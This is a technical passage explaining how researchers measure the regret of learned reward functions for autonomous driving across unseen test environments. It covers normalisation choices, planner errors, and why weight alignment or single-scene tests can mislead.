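# Regret of a Learned Reward Function Across Test Environments in Autonomous Driving

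## What is being measured, and where does the measure come from?

The regret of a learned reward function is what a user loses when a car drives by that function instead of by what the user actually wants. Suppose a car on a three-lane highway has to merge into the left lane, where there is already another vehicle. It can speed up and merge ahead of that vehicle, or slow down and merge behind it. The car has learned from earlier evidence roughly how its passenger weighs progress against distance from other cars, but it penalizes closeness slightly less than the passenger would. This error makes no difference on an empty road, but here it may lead the car to squeeze into a gap that the passenger would have left alone. Regret measures that loss by the passenger's own preferences, and researchers average it over many scenes that were not used in the learning.

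### Environments, weights and planners

An environment is one driving scene: the road, the other vehicles, the obstacles and the start state. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) define it as a Markov decision process (the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions) without a reward function. They leave the reward function out because a single one has to work in every environment the car will meet. Their merging task has two other cars, moving at constant speed, and two traffic cones. Shifting the starting positions of these four objects gives about 274,000 environments for design and another 91,000 for deployment.

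In each environment the car follows a trajectory, the sequence of its states (position, heading, speed) and controls (steering, acceleration). A feature measures one property of a trajectory. He and Dragan use six: deviation from a goal speed, control effort, distance from the centre of the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and how far the car strays past the fences at the road's edge. The weights say how much each feature counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

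R(trajectory) = w · features(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

This form has some flexibility because the features themselves can be nonlinear. The speed feature is a squared deviation, and the feature for closeness to another car is a bell-shaped function that peaks at that car's position. However, someone has to design the right features first.

The planner is the program that searches an environment for the trajectory with the highest reward under the weights it is given. Given the true weights w*, which express what the user wants, it returns the trajectory that is best for the user. Given the learned weights w, it returns the trajectory the car will drive. Regret is the true reward of the first trajectory minus the true reward of the second. The learned reward affects regret only by determining which trajectory the car drives.

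A learned reward usually comes from one of three kinds of evidence.

- **Demonstrations.** A person drives, and the learner looks for weights under which that driving would score well, a procedure with the name inverse reinforcement learning.
- **Choices between trajectories.** A person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed because some things, an aggressive driving manoeuvre for instance, are hard to demonstrate.
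- **Proxy rewards.** A designer writes a reward function that works in the environments at hand, and the learner treats it as evidence about the true reward instead of taking it literally.

### Why the experiment needs a simulated user

There is an obvious hole in all this. The calculation needs w*, and nobody has w* for a real person.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both of them could drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Perhaps drivers really maximise personal happiness, but that doesn't help a programmer who must write happiness as a function of lanes and distances.

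Abbeel and Ng's two experiments show the difference a known w* makes. In the first, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They drew the true weights at random and computed the expert's behaviour from them, so they could plot the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. In the second, one of them drove a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, and "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, the algorithm imitated every style. But there was no true reward for this driving, so they could not report performance under one and compared features instead. In the nice style, the figure for time in the right lane was 0.598 for the human and 0.604 for the learned behaviour. These values are close, but they don't show how much a nice driver would have minded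 the remaining differences.

To compute regret, experimenters can use a simulated user whose true weights, w*, they choose and hide from the learner. A program answers the learner's questions or produces demonstrations according to w*, usually with some error added to mimic human inconsistency. Once the learning is over, the experimenter uses w* to compute the regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, a review of how researchers score reward learning, write that this is the usual practice because testing an algorithm requires a known reward function, and those of real users are unknown.

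A simulated user is convenient, but it has a preference that the features can express, and it errs in the way the experimenter programmed. Low regret therefore shows only that the method can recover a preference of that form from answers of that kind. Whether real passengers have such preferences and make such errors is a separate question that is hard to answer.

### From apprenticeship learning to test regret

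The idea is older than its present name. Abbeel and Ng judged a policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) by its value under the expert's unknown reward, and they proved a guarantee about that value without ever learning the reward. The argument is short. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the value of a policy is w* · μ, where μ is the vector of feature totals the policy can expect to collect, with later steps discounted. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then, for weights scaled to length at most one,

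|w* · μ(learner) − w* · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every such weight vector, including the true one, even if it is unknown. Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the correct weights, only behave well when judged by them. Regret likewise measures how good the behavior is under the correct weights, not how closely the learned weights match them.

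Their measure still differs from test regret in two ways. It compares the learner with the expert, who may not be driving as well as possible, and its guarantee covers only the setting in which the expert gave the demonstrations. The inequality does not apply when the learned weights are used on a different road, because no one has measured the expert's feature totals there.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, closed both gaps. Their score, the "expected value difference", starts from the best policy under the learned reward, works out what that policy earns under the true reward, and subtracts this from what the truly best policy earns. That is absolute regret in all but name, for policies instead of single trajectories. They computed it in the environment where the learning took place and again in four new random environments,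 which they labelled "transfer". (The same three authors had moved in this direction a year earlier: the videos that accompany *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show the learned highway policies on a stretch of road not used in training.)

One of Levine and colleagues' tasks was a three-lane highway, shared with police and other vehicles, on which the car could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The true preference was for speed, except that within two car-lengths of a police vehicle the car should go no faster than twice the speed of traffic. A weighted sum of one speed feature and one distance feature cannot express this preference, because speed is good or bad depending on whether police are nearby. Levine and colleagues' method could express it because it fits the reward as a flexible nonlinear function of the features.

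With distances coded as yes-or-no thresholds, the new method beat the older ones only modestly on the training roads but by a wide margin on the transfer roads. The older methods had found rewards that produced tolerable driving on the training roads but relied on the wrong features, and testing on those roads alone would have missed most of the problem. With distances coded as continuous numbers, the linear methods struggled even on the training roads. The comparison is weaker evidence that nonlinear methods are better in general. Levine and colleagues say that they chose tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and that they would expect the older methods to do about as well with good features.

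They also ran the police task with human demonstrations and could still compute the score, because the drivers were trying to follow a policy that the experimenters had fixed beforehand. This setup falls between a simulated user and a real one, since a person controls the car but follows a preference that isn't their own.

By 2018 the quantity had its present name and was central to research on reward design. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) made regret in unseen test environments their primary metric. They started from the observation that designers adjust a reward function until the behaviour looks right, which guarantees good behaviour only in the environment the designer was looking at. They built on inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that infers a belief about the true reward from the proxy a designer wrote.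 Their experiments learned in one environment and tested in many random ones, using simulated answers throughout. Neither task involved driving. One was choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was navigating a small grid. Three years later, He and Dragan applied the approach to the merging car and averaged regret over 500 environments drawn from the deployment set.

Preference learning borrowed the concept of regret from robust shortest-path problems, in which the planner does not know in advance how long each stretch of road will take. The regret of a route is how much worse it turns out than the best route for the travel times that actually occur. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, applied this idea to a learned path, with the user's weights as the unknown quantities instead of the travel times. They scored paths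 because users do not care which weights a motion planner uses, and many turn to preference learning precisely because they find weights difficult to state. They defined regret as a ratio of costs, whereas Levine and colleagues had used a difference. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found both definitions in use.

"Regret" also has two related meanings. In online learning, cumulative regret adds up what a learner loses in each round while it is still finding out which action is best, whereas the regret of a learned reward evaluates only the final reward function and doesn't count the questions asked while learning it. The regret model of human choice is a hypothesis that people compare two trajectories by how far each falls short of the best that was possible.

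### The Driver simulation

Much of the evidence on regret in driving comes from a small simulation called Driver, which has a multi-lane road, the learner's car and one other car. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method for learning from choices in an autonomous driving domain in 2017. He and Dragan's merging task builds on an open-source environment that Sadigh and others proposed in 2016. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also use Driver, and cite five earlier papers that did. Bıyık's 2022 Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, defines Driver's four features exactly. Each is an average over the trajectory, in the simulation's own units.

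| Feature | Quantity averaged | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30d²) | d: distance to the nearest lane centre |
| Speed | (v − 1)² | v: speed of the car |
| Heading | cos θ | θ: angle between the car and the road |
| Closeness | exp(−(7a² + 3b²)) | a, b: distance to the other car across and along the road |

The lane keeping and heading features are highest, at 1, when the car is on a lane centre and points straight down the road, so an ordinary driver gives them positive weights. The speed feature grows as the car's speed departs from 1 in either direction, and closeness grows as the other car gets nearer, so the same driver gives both negative weights. Closeness drops to about 0.05 when the other car is one unit directly ahead, so it has almost no influence on the reward until the two cars are near each other.

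Bıyık also describes an ExtendedDriver with ten features. It adds the closest approach to the other car, jerk, distance travelled, and three indicators for the car's final lane. The original four features capture progress, which the merging car was trading away at the start, only indirectly through speed.

Nothing in either list refers to pedestrians, traffic lights or weather. This simplicity makes planning fast, which matters because computing regret requires running the planner twice in every test environment, once with the learned weights and once with the true ones. He and Dragan's planner, working on 500 problems at a time, produced about 158 trajectories per second in their simplified driving world. At that rate, scoring one learned reward in 500 environments takes between six and seven seconds, which is fast enough to repeat after every question put to the user.

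## How is the regret computed?

In each test environment M, the experimenter plans once with the true weights w* and once with the learned weights w, scores both trajectories with the true reward, and subtracts. If scenes differ a lot in how much reward is at stake, the experimenter also divides by a normalising term. The mean over all the environments is the mean test regret. Let ξ_w* and ξ_w be the two trajectories (ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the usual symbol), φ(ξ) the features of a trajectory, and R_w(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) its reward under the weights w. Then

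absolute regret in M = R_w*(ξ_w*) − R_w*(ξ_w)

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses the same definition for policies, namely the regret under one reward function of following the policy that is optimal for another.

Multiplying the true weights w* by ten also multiplies the absolute regret of a given drive by ten. The length of w has no effect on regret, because scaling up all the learned weights equally doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. Absolute regrets from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same features and fixed the length of w*, as Wilde and colleagues did in 2020 by sampling w* with length one.

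The formula also assumes that each plan has a single outcome. This holds in He and Dragan's merging task, where the other cars keep a constant speed, so the same controls always lead to the same features. If the other drivers reacted at random, each score would have to be an average over many simulated runs.

### Four scenes by hand

In this example, the reward is progress minus k times closeness. The passenger's true k is 2, but the car has learned k = 1, so it penalises closeness half as much as the passenger would. In every scene the car can overtake the vehicle ahead, follow it, or stop, and stopping has zero progress and zero closeness. The brackets give progress and closeness, and bold marks the highest-scoring option under each reward.

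| Scene | Overtake | Follow | True reward (overtake, follow, stop) | Learned reward (overtake, follow, stop) | Absolute regret | Range-normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | (6, 0.5) | 4, **5**, 0 | **7**, 5.5, 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | (10, 0.5) | (6, 0.5) | **9**, 5, 0 | **9.5**, 5.5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (10, 6) | (6, 1) | −2, **4**, 0 | 4, **5**, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (10, 4.4) | (6, 0.5) | 1.2, **5**, 0 | **5.6**, 5.5, 0 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
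| Mean | | | | | 1.2 | 0.24 |

In scene A the car overtakes, which is worth 4 to the passenger, while following would have been worth 5, so the regret is 1. In B there is plenty of room and both rewards favour overtaking, so the regret is zero. C is the most crowded scene, but the experimenter can't use it to detect that the learned reward penalises closeness too little, because overtaking there is so tight that even the learned reward rates it below following. The regret is largest in D, where the gap is slightly wider than in C. The learned reward rates overtaking only 0.1 above following, but overtaking is worth 3.8 less to the passenger.

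The regret depends on which reward function is true and which is learned. If the true value were k = 1 and the car had learned k = 2, it would follow in scene D and its regret there would be only 0.1.

The same four scenes can score any other learned k against the true value of 2.

| Learned k | Scenes where the car drives the wrong trajectory | Mean absolute regret |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | A, C, D (overtakes) | 2.7 |
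| 0.8 to 1.03 | A, D (overtakes) | 1.2 |
| 1.03 to 1.6 | A (overtakes) | 0.25 |
| 1.6 to 6 | none | 0 |
| 6 to 12 | C (stops) | 1 |
| 12 to 20 | A, C, D (stops) | 3.5 |

As the learned reward varies, the regret stays constant until one of the car's choices changes, and then it jumps. Errors in both directions can raise the regret. For example, a car whose learned reward penalises closeness far too heavily will stand still behind traffic that the passenger would have been happy to follow.

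### Why exact regret is never negative, and why it is convex

When the planner searches M with the true weights w*, ξ_w is among the trajectories it can choose. The trajectory it chooses, ξ_w*, must therefore score at least as well under those weights, so R_w*(ξ_w*) ≥ R_w*(ξ_w) and the difference is zero or more. This holds provided that both searches cover the same trajectories and the search with w* finds the best one.

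Now hold the driven trajectory fixed at some ξ′ and let the true weights vary. The regret is

max over ξ of [w* · φ(ξ)] − w* · φ(ξ′)

Every term inside the maximum is linear in w*, so the maximum is convex (it never bends downwards). The regret is this maximum minus another linear function, so it is convex too. *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring* (Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith, 2021) proves this for robots that tour a set of regions to collect data. In scene D, with the car overtaking, the regret is zero up to a true k of about 1.03. It then grows by 3.9 per unit of k until k = 12, where stopping becomes the best option, and by 4.4 per unit after that.

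Convexity helps find the largest possible regret when the true weights are uncertain. If the experimenter knows only that the true k lies between 1 and 3, the largest possible regret of overtaking in D must be at one end of that interval. The regret is 0 at k = 1 and 7.7 at k = 3, so the largest is 7.7. With many weights, the candidates that fit a user's answers so far form a solid with flat sides, and the largest regret is at one of its corners.

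It also affects how one should choose simulated users. Suppose half the passengers have k = 0.5 and half have k = 1.5. Overtaking in D gives the first group a regret of zero and the second group a regret of 1.85, for an average of about 0.93. For an "average passenger" with k = 1, the regret is zero. Because regret is convex in w*, averaging the weights first can understate the average regret but never overstate it. To estimate a population's regret, an experimenter has to test against many sets of true weights and average the regrets rather than the weights.

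None of this holds for the learned weights. The regret is a step function of w, as the second table shows, which makes it awkward to optimise.

### Absolute, range-normalised and ratio regret

Absolute regret is in the units of the true reward. A loss of 1 may be serious in a scene where all options lie within 2 of each other, and trivial where they span 50. Two normalisations are common:

range-normalised regret = (R_w*(ξ_w*) − R_w*(ξ_w)) / (R_w*(ξ_w*) − r_min)

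ratio regret = 1 − R_w*(ξ_w) / R_w*(ξ_w*)

Here r_min is the lowest true reward of any trajectory in the scene. Range-normalised regret runs from 0 for the best trajectory to 1 for the worst. Ratio regret is the share of the best possible reward that the car did not obtain. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call ratio regret "relative regret", while He and Dragan use that term for range-normalised regret.

The ratio regret and the range-normalised regret agree in scenes A and D, at 0.2 and 0.76, only because stopping is the worst option there and earns exactly zero. The ratio regret depends on where the reward's zero point is set. If every trajectory in D earned a bonus of 10, no choice would change. The absolute regret would still be 3.8 and the range-normalised regret 0.76, but the ratio regret would fall to 1 − 11.2/15, or about 0.25.

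Negative rewards cause a worse problem. If the best trajectory earns −4 and the car drives one that earns −5, the formula gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which wrongly implies that the car beat the optimum. Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio in that case, which gives a sensible 0.2. Inverting does not help when rewards can take either sign, and they write that the rewards then need normalising. A best reward near zero is just as bad. If it is 0.1 and the car earns −0.4, the ratio regret is 5 for a loss of half a unit, and one such scene can dominate the mean of a hundred others. If the best option is to stop and stopping earns zero, the ratio is undefined.

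Driving is prone to all of this because a typical reward adds something good (progress) to something bad (closeness). Ratios suit costs that are always positive, such as travel time. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues used such a ratio, dividing the learned path's cost by the lowest possible cost. For the Driver simulation, where a reward describes the behaviour, they switched to one minus the ratio.

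Range normalisation also has a weakness, because it depends on r_min. A very bad option in a scene makes ordinary mistakes look small, even if nobody would choose that option. If the car in scene D could also ram the other vehicle, with progress 10, closeness 20 and a true reward of −30, it would still overtake and lose 3.8. But the range would grow from 5 to 35, and the normalised regret would drop from 0.76 to 0.11.

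Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, normalise in a third way. They study cars that mispredict other drivers. After the drive they work out, with the car's own reward, how much better it could have done given what the others really did. In one scene the car expects a stopped truck to pull away, starts a lane change and crashes. In the other it swerves hard at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic. The absolute regrets are 11.4 and 11.7, so the crash comes out as marginally the smaller failure. Nakamura and colleagues replace each reward with a probability,

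P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / sum of exp(R) over all candidate trajectories

and define regret as the highest probability minus the probability of the trajectory driven. The crash now scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

With the true reward, this formula gives 0.46 for scene A and 0.95 for scene D. It needs no worst case, and a very bad option like ramming hardly affects it because its probability is almost zero. But the result depends on the length of w*. Doubling the true weights raises scene A's value from 0.46 to 0.76, although the passenger's preferences are the same. The result also depends on the list of candidates, because near-copies of the best trajectory split its probability. For scoring learned rewards, range normalisation is probably still the better default, provided that the experimenter reports how r_min was obtained and gives the absolute figure too.

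### How He and Dragan score a reward

He and Dragan, for example, test the car in 500 uniformly sampled deployment environments. In each one, it drives for 10 time steps, planning 10 steps ahead and replanning after 5. They then compute the range-normalised regret, because the highest and lowest rewards vary with the placement of cars and cones, so absolute regret would not compare environments fairly.

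Their appendix prints the formula with two equalities:

regret_w = (r_max − r_w) / (r_max − r_min) = (r_w* − r_min) / (r_w* − r_min)

The first is right. The second is a misprint, since its numerator and denominator are identical and it would give every reward function a regret of 1. The highest true reward is what the true weights earn, so r_max = r_w*, and the last numerator should be r_w* − r_w:

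regret_w = (r_w* − r_w) / (r_w* − r_min)

He and Dragan do not explain how they find r_min, which matters because three of their six features (deviation from the goal speed, control effort and distance past the fences) can get worse without limit. In the worst trajectory, the car is therefore likely to steer and accelerate as hard as the simulation permits, probably off the road, so r_min depends on the simulation's limits. Their regret values are fine for ranking methods on the same set of scenes, but a value such as 0.05 has little meaning outside their simulation.

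Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 500 scenes scored between 0 and 1, the standard error of the mean is at most about 0.022, and it is smaller when most scenes score near zero.

### Scoring a belief

So far, the learner has output one set of weights. Many methods instead output a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true weights, and there are two ways to compute regret from it.

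Regret can be computed from a belief over the weights in two ways. The first is to average the weights over the belief, plan with that mean, and compute the regret of the resulting plan. Mindermann and colleagues compute their test regret this way, and Wilde and colleagues' 2020 algorithm likewise returns the best path for the expected weights. The second is to draw many sets of weights from the belief, plan with each, compute each plan's regret against w*, and average the regrets.

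The regret of the mean and the average regret of the draws can differ a lot. Suppose the belief in the four-scene example puts half its probability on k = 1 and half on k = 3. The mean is 2, which is the true value, so the regret of the mean is 0. A draw of k = 1 has a mean absolute regret of 1.2 and a draw of k = 3 has none, so the average regret of the draws is 0.6. The regret of the mean describes a car that acts on its best estimate, while the average over draws is sensitive to how unsure the learner still is.

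Planning with the mean weights finds the trajectory with the highest expected reward under the belief. This is because the reward is linear in the weights, so a trajectory's expected reward, E[w · φ(ξ)], equals E[w] · φ(ξ). The same trajectory also has the lowest expected regret if the true weights are a draw from the belief. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) call this expected regret the Bayesian regret. They prove that if some policy brings it to zero in every environment of a set, then the mean reward function leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. For rewards that are not linear in their weights, such as neural networks, the planner should average the rewards instead of the weights.

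This holds on average over the belief, but for a particular w* the mean can have higher regret than the draws have on average. Suppose the belief puts 80% on k = 4 and 20% on k = 19, and the true value is still 2. The mean is 7, so the car stops in scene C and the regret is 1. The draws have regrets of 0 and 3.5, and their weighted average is 0.7.

He and Dragan use both quantities. Their learning curves show the regret of the mean, but they judge how revealing a proposed environment is by averaging the regret over weights drawn from the belief. Readers who compare numbers across papers, or across two plots in one paper, need to check which quantity each number represents.

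### When the planner gets it wrong

Everything above assumes that the planner finds the best trajectory, but real planners often don't. He and Dragan's planner starts with a sequence of controls, simulates the resulting trajectory, and improves it in 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the reward fastest. This search can end at a local optimum, a trajectory that is better than all similar ones but worse than a very different one. For example, merging ahead of another car and merging behind it are both good, but everything in between is a collision, so a search that starts on one side may never reach the other.

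If the search with w* falls short of the true optimum by some amount e, then

computed regret = actual loss of the driven trajectory − e

The four scenes show what can go wrong.

- In A, the search with the true weights gets stuck on overtaking. Both trajectories are now the same and the computed regret is 0 instead of 1.
- In B, the search with the learned weights gets stuck on following. The computed regret is 9 − 5 = 4, although there is nothing wrong with the learned weights in that scene.
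- In D, the search with the true weights gets stuck on overtaking, while the search with the learned weights stumbles on following. The computed regret is 1.2 − 5 = −3.8.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make the general point that scoring a reward function by the behaviour optimised for it mixes failures of the optimiser with failures of the reward. Exact regret is never negative, so the negative value in the last case at least reveals a planner error, whereas the errors in A and B look like ordinary results. Setting negative values to zero makes matters worse, because it hides the only visible sign of planner error and leaves in the errors that raise the mean.

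Wilde and colleagues met this problem in their 2020 Driver experiments. Their optimiser, a standard routine called L-BFGS, sometimes returned poor paths, so they compared each result with a table of pre-sampled paths and used a path from the table if it scored better under the same weights. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the best path may be missing from the table too. Adding the learned trajectory to the candidates for the true optimum takes little extra computation and ensures that the reference scores at least as high as that trajectory, so the computed regret can't be negative.

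Exact planning is sometimes infeasible. The touring problem of Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Their reference is an approximate solution, and they note that the learned tours can collect more reward than the reference does. After 20 questions to a simulated user, the learned tours collected 95% of the reference reward. The ratio regret is 0.05 against that reference and at least 0.05 against the true optimum, which is unknown.

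Some planners choose from a short list of candidate trajectories instead of searching freely. For these, Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, splits the regret into two parts that add up exactly:

total regret = (best of all trajectories − best on the list) + (best on the list − trajectory chosen)

Wu calls the first part support regret and the second selection regret. Only selection regret is evidence about the learned reward. If the list in scene D contained only overtaking and stopping, the car would still overtake and lose 3.8, but the whole loss would be support regret, because the car would have made the same choice with perfect weights.

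Support regret is hard to measure in practice. Wu examined a planner with 32 candidate trajectories per scene on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, using the benchmark's driving score as the true reward. In a small check, the best candidate scored 1.4% higher than the chosen one over 16 training scenes and 2.2% higher over four validation scenes. Support regret remained unknown because the stored data contained no trajectories beyond the 32 candidates.

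Replanning causes a subtler error. He and Dragan score 10 steps of driving, but the plan that the car makes after step 5 presumably looks ahead to step 15. Even a perfect optimiser may then give up some reward in steps 6 to 10 to gain more in later steps that aren't scored. Planning with the true weights may therefore not earn the highest possible reward over the ten scored steps, so regret can be slightly negative even when the optimiser doesn't get stuck in a local optimum. The effect is probably small in a merging task, where most of the reward depends on one early decision.

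### Pseudocode and cost

The version below uses range normalisation and includes the guards against planner error.

```
input: true weights w*, learned weights w, test environments M_1 ... M_N

for each environment M:
    pool = pre-sampled trajectories for M
    add plan(M, w*), plan(M, w) and plan(M, -w*) to pool

    best   = highest true reward in pool
    worst  = lowest true reward in pool
    driven = true reward of the trajectory in pool
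             that the learned reward rates highest

    if best > worst:  regret[M] = (best - driven) / (best - worst)
    else:             regret[M] = 0

return the mean of regret
```

Planning with −w* negates the true reward, so the planner looks for the worst trajectory. Since the driven trajectory is in the pool, every value lies between 0 and 1. Choosing the driven trajectory from the whole pool gives the learned reward a better planner than the car may have on board. This is appropriate for judging the reward, but to judge the car as it would really drive, the experimenter should score plan(M, w) directly.

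Evaluating one learned reward in N environments requires solving 2N planning problems for absolute or ratio regret, and 3N for range-normalised regret. The runs with w* and −w* do not depend on what the car has learned, so the experimenter can store and reuse them. Scoring L learned rewards then requires solving N(L + 2) problems instead of 3NL. Reusing the scenes also makes comparisons fairer, because every reward is tested on the same scenes. Wu makes this exact pairing a condition for claiming that one planner improves on another.

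In He and Dragan's experiments, simulated designers went through nine rounds. Scoring the mean of the belief after each round in the same 500 environments would take 5,500 planning problems. Their planner would solve these in 35 seconds in batches, or in 36 minutes one at a time, at 2.57 problems a second. Averaging over 500 draws from the belief instead would take 250,000 planning problems with learned weights per round. Even in batches, that is about 26 minutes per round, or about four hours for all nine.

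## Why not compare the weights, or test in a single scene?

An experimenter who knows the true weights could compare them with the learned weights instead of planning, or could plan only in the scene where the learning took place. Both shortcuts are common, but either can give a badly wrong idea of how the car will drive.

The usual way to compare weights is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

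alignment = (w · w*) / (‖w‖ × ‖w*‖)

Alignment is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. The mean squared weight error is the average of the squared differences between corresponding weights. It depends on the vectors' lengths, so an experimenter should normalise both vectors in the same way before using it. If both have length one and there are n features, the error equals 2(1 − alignment)/n and gives no information beyond alignment.

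In the four-scene example, the true weights are (1, −2) and the learned weights are (1, −1), so the alignment is 3/√10, or 0.95. The alignment is the same in every scene because the weights don't change, but the range-normalised regret runs from 0 in scenes B and C to 0.76 in scene D. The results for other learned values of k are as follows.

| Learned k (true k = 2) | Alignment | Scenes where the car drives the wrong trajectory | Mean absolute regret |
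|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A, D | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | A | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.96 | none | 0 |
| 7 | 0.95 | C | 1 |

The estimates k = 1 and k = 7 have exactly the same alignment, but they fail in different scenes. The estimate k = 5 produces perfect driving, although k = 1.5 is better aligned.

Alignment also depends on the units of the features. If the experimenter multiplies every closeness value by ten, the weights on closeness shrink to −0.2 and −0.1. The car drives exactly as before, but the alignment rises from 0.95 to 0.995. Alignments from two papers with different features are therefore hard to compare.

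### Why the reward obtained changes in steps

In the four scenes, regret stayed constant as the learned k varied, except for jumps where one of the car's choices changed. Scene D has such a jump at a k of about 1.03, where overtaking and following score equally under the learned reward but the passenger prefers one of them. Near that point, an error of 0.01 in k can affect regret a great deal, even though an error of 0.8 elsewhere may not affect it at all.

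Steps are unsurprising when the car has three options, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that they also occur in continuous problems. When a robot plans around an obstacle, a range of weights can lead to the same tightest feasible path on one side. The planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough. Wilde and colleagues found the same pattern in Driver, whose controls are continuous. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a user's true weights. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting paths clustered at a few values.

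The best behaviour can also change smoothly with the weights, as when the car can freely adjust its following distance. Regret then grows only with the square of a small weight error, because the true reward is nearly flat around its best point. A real driving problem probably has both jumps and smooth changes, and we can't tell from alignment which will occur in a given scene.

### Two estimates that swap places

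Wilde and Alonso-Mora demonstrate the problem using a robot that moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs. The planner chooses the radius of the arcs. The two features are negative path length and negative total squared jerk, and the user's weights for them are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). Each has an alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01 relative to the user's weights.

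| | True reward, scene 1 | Regret, scene 1 | True reward, scene 2 | Regret, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

The scenes differ only in where the goal is. In scene 1, A is clearly better, and an experimenter who tested there alone would choose it. In scene 2, B drives perfectly and A does not. Alignment cannot separate the two estimates in either scene, and regret in one scene gives the wrong order for the other. (The printed results list B's relative reward in scene 2 as 0.1. This must be a misprint for 1, as its regret there is zero.)

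### How bad can it get?

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case results. Theorem 1 is that absolute regret is unbounded whenever alignment is even slightly below 1. A version of the merging example illustrates this. The true k is 2 and the learned k is 1.99, which gives an alignment of 0.999998. The car can stop, for a reward of 0, or overtake with progress 1,995 and closeness 1,000. Overtaking has a learned reward of +5, so the car overtakes, but its true reward to the passenger is −5. If both features were a thousand times larger, the regret would grow from 5 to 5,000.

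Normalising the regret causes the same problem at any feature size, so it can arise without a closeness of a million, which no real road has. If both features are 100,000 times smaller than in the original pair, the absolute regret is a negligible 0.00005. But the car has still picked the worse of its two options, so its range-normalised regret is 1.

Theorem 2 is about testing in a single scene and uses relative reward, the reward obtained as a share of the best obtainable. However close to 1 the relative reward is in training, there are test scenes where it can't be guaranteed to be above 0. For example, the car that learned k = 1 has a relative reward of 1 in scene B. In a test scene where following is the same as in B but overtaking brings progress 12 and closeness 6, the learned reward is 6 for overtaking and 5.5 for following. The car therefore overtakes, and the passenger gets a reward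 of 0 out of a possible 5.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives an even simpler example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst outcome. No amount of testing in the original environment would have revealed the error, because the agent never had to choose between B and C.

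### What a small weight error does guarantee

Weight errors aren't irrelevant, of course. If the learned weights are exactly right, the car drives correctly in every scene, and a short derivation shows how much of this survives when they are slightly wrong. Let d be the features of the truly best trajectory minus the features of the one the car drives. Then

regret = w* · d ≥ 0

margin = −w · d ≥ 0

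The margin is how much higher the learned reward rates the driven trajectory than the truly best one. It can't be negative, since the planner picked the driven trajectory for its learned reward. Adding the two lines gives

regret + margin = (w* − w) · d

and therefore

regret ≤ (w* − w) · d ≤ ‖w* − w‖ × ‖d‖

So regret is at most the weight error times the distance between the two trajectories' features. In the example, w* − w is (0, −1).

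| Scene | d | (w* − w) · d | Regret | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, −2.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | (−4, −3.9) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

In A, the learned reward is much higher for overtaking than for following, and the bound is loose. In D, the two learned rewards are almost equal, so the regret is nearly as large as the product. For a given weight error and feature distance, a mistake causes the most regret when the learned rewards of the two actions are nearly equal.

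The identity is standard in online inverse linear optimisation, where a learner watches someone choose the best option in a series of changing situations and infers the weights behind those choices. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, uses it to bound regret and margin together. Regret is also the usual score in that field. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, prove that with n weights, total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to n ln T, even though the available options change from round to round.

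At first sight the bound contradicts Theorem 1. To see why it doesn't, rescale the learned weights, which has no effect on the driving, to whatever length makes ‖w* − w‖ smallest. For alignments of zero or more, this gives

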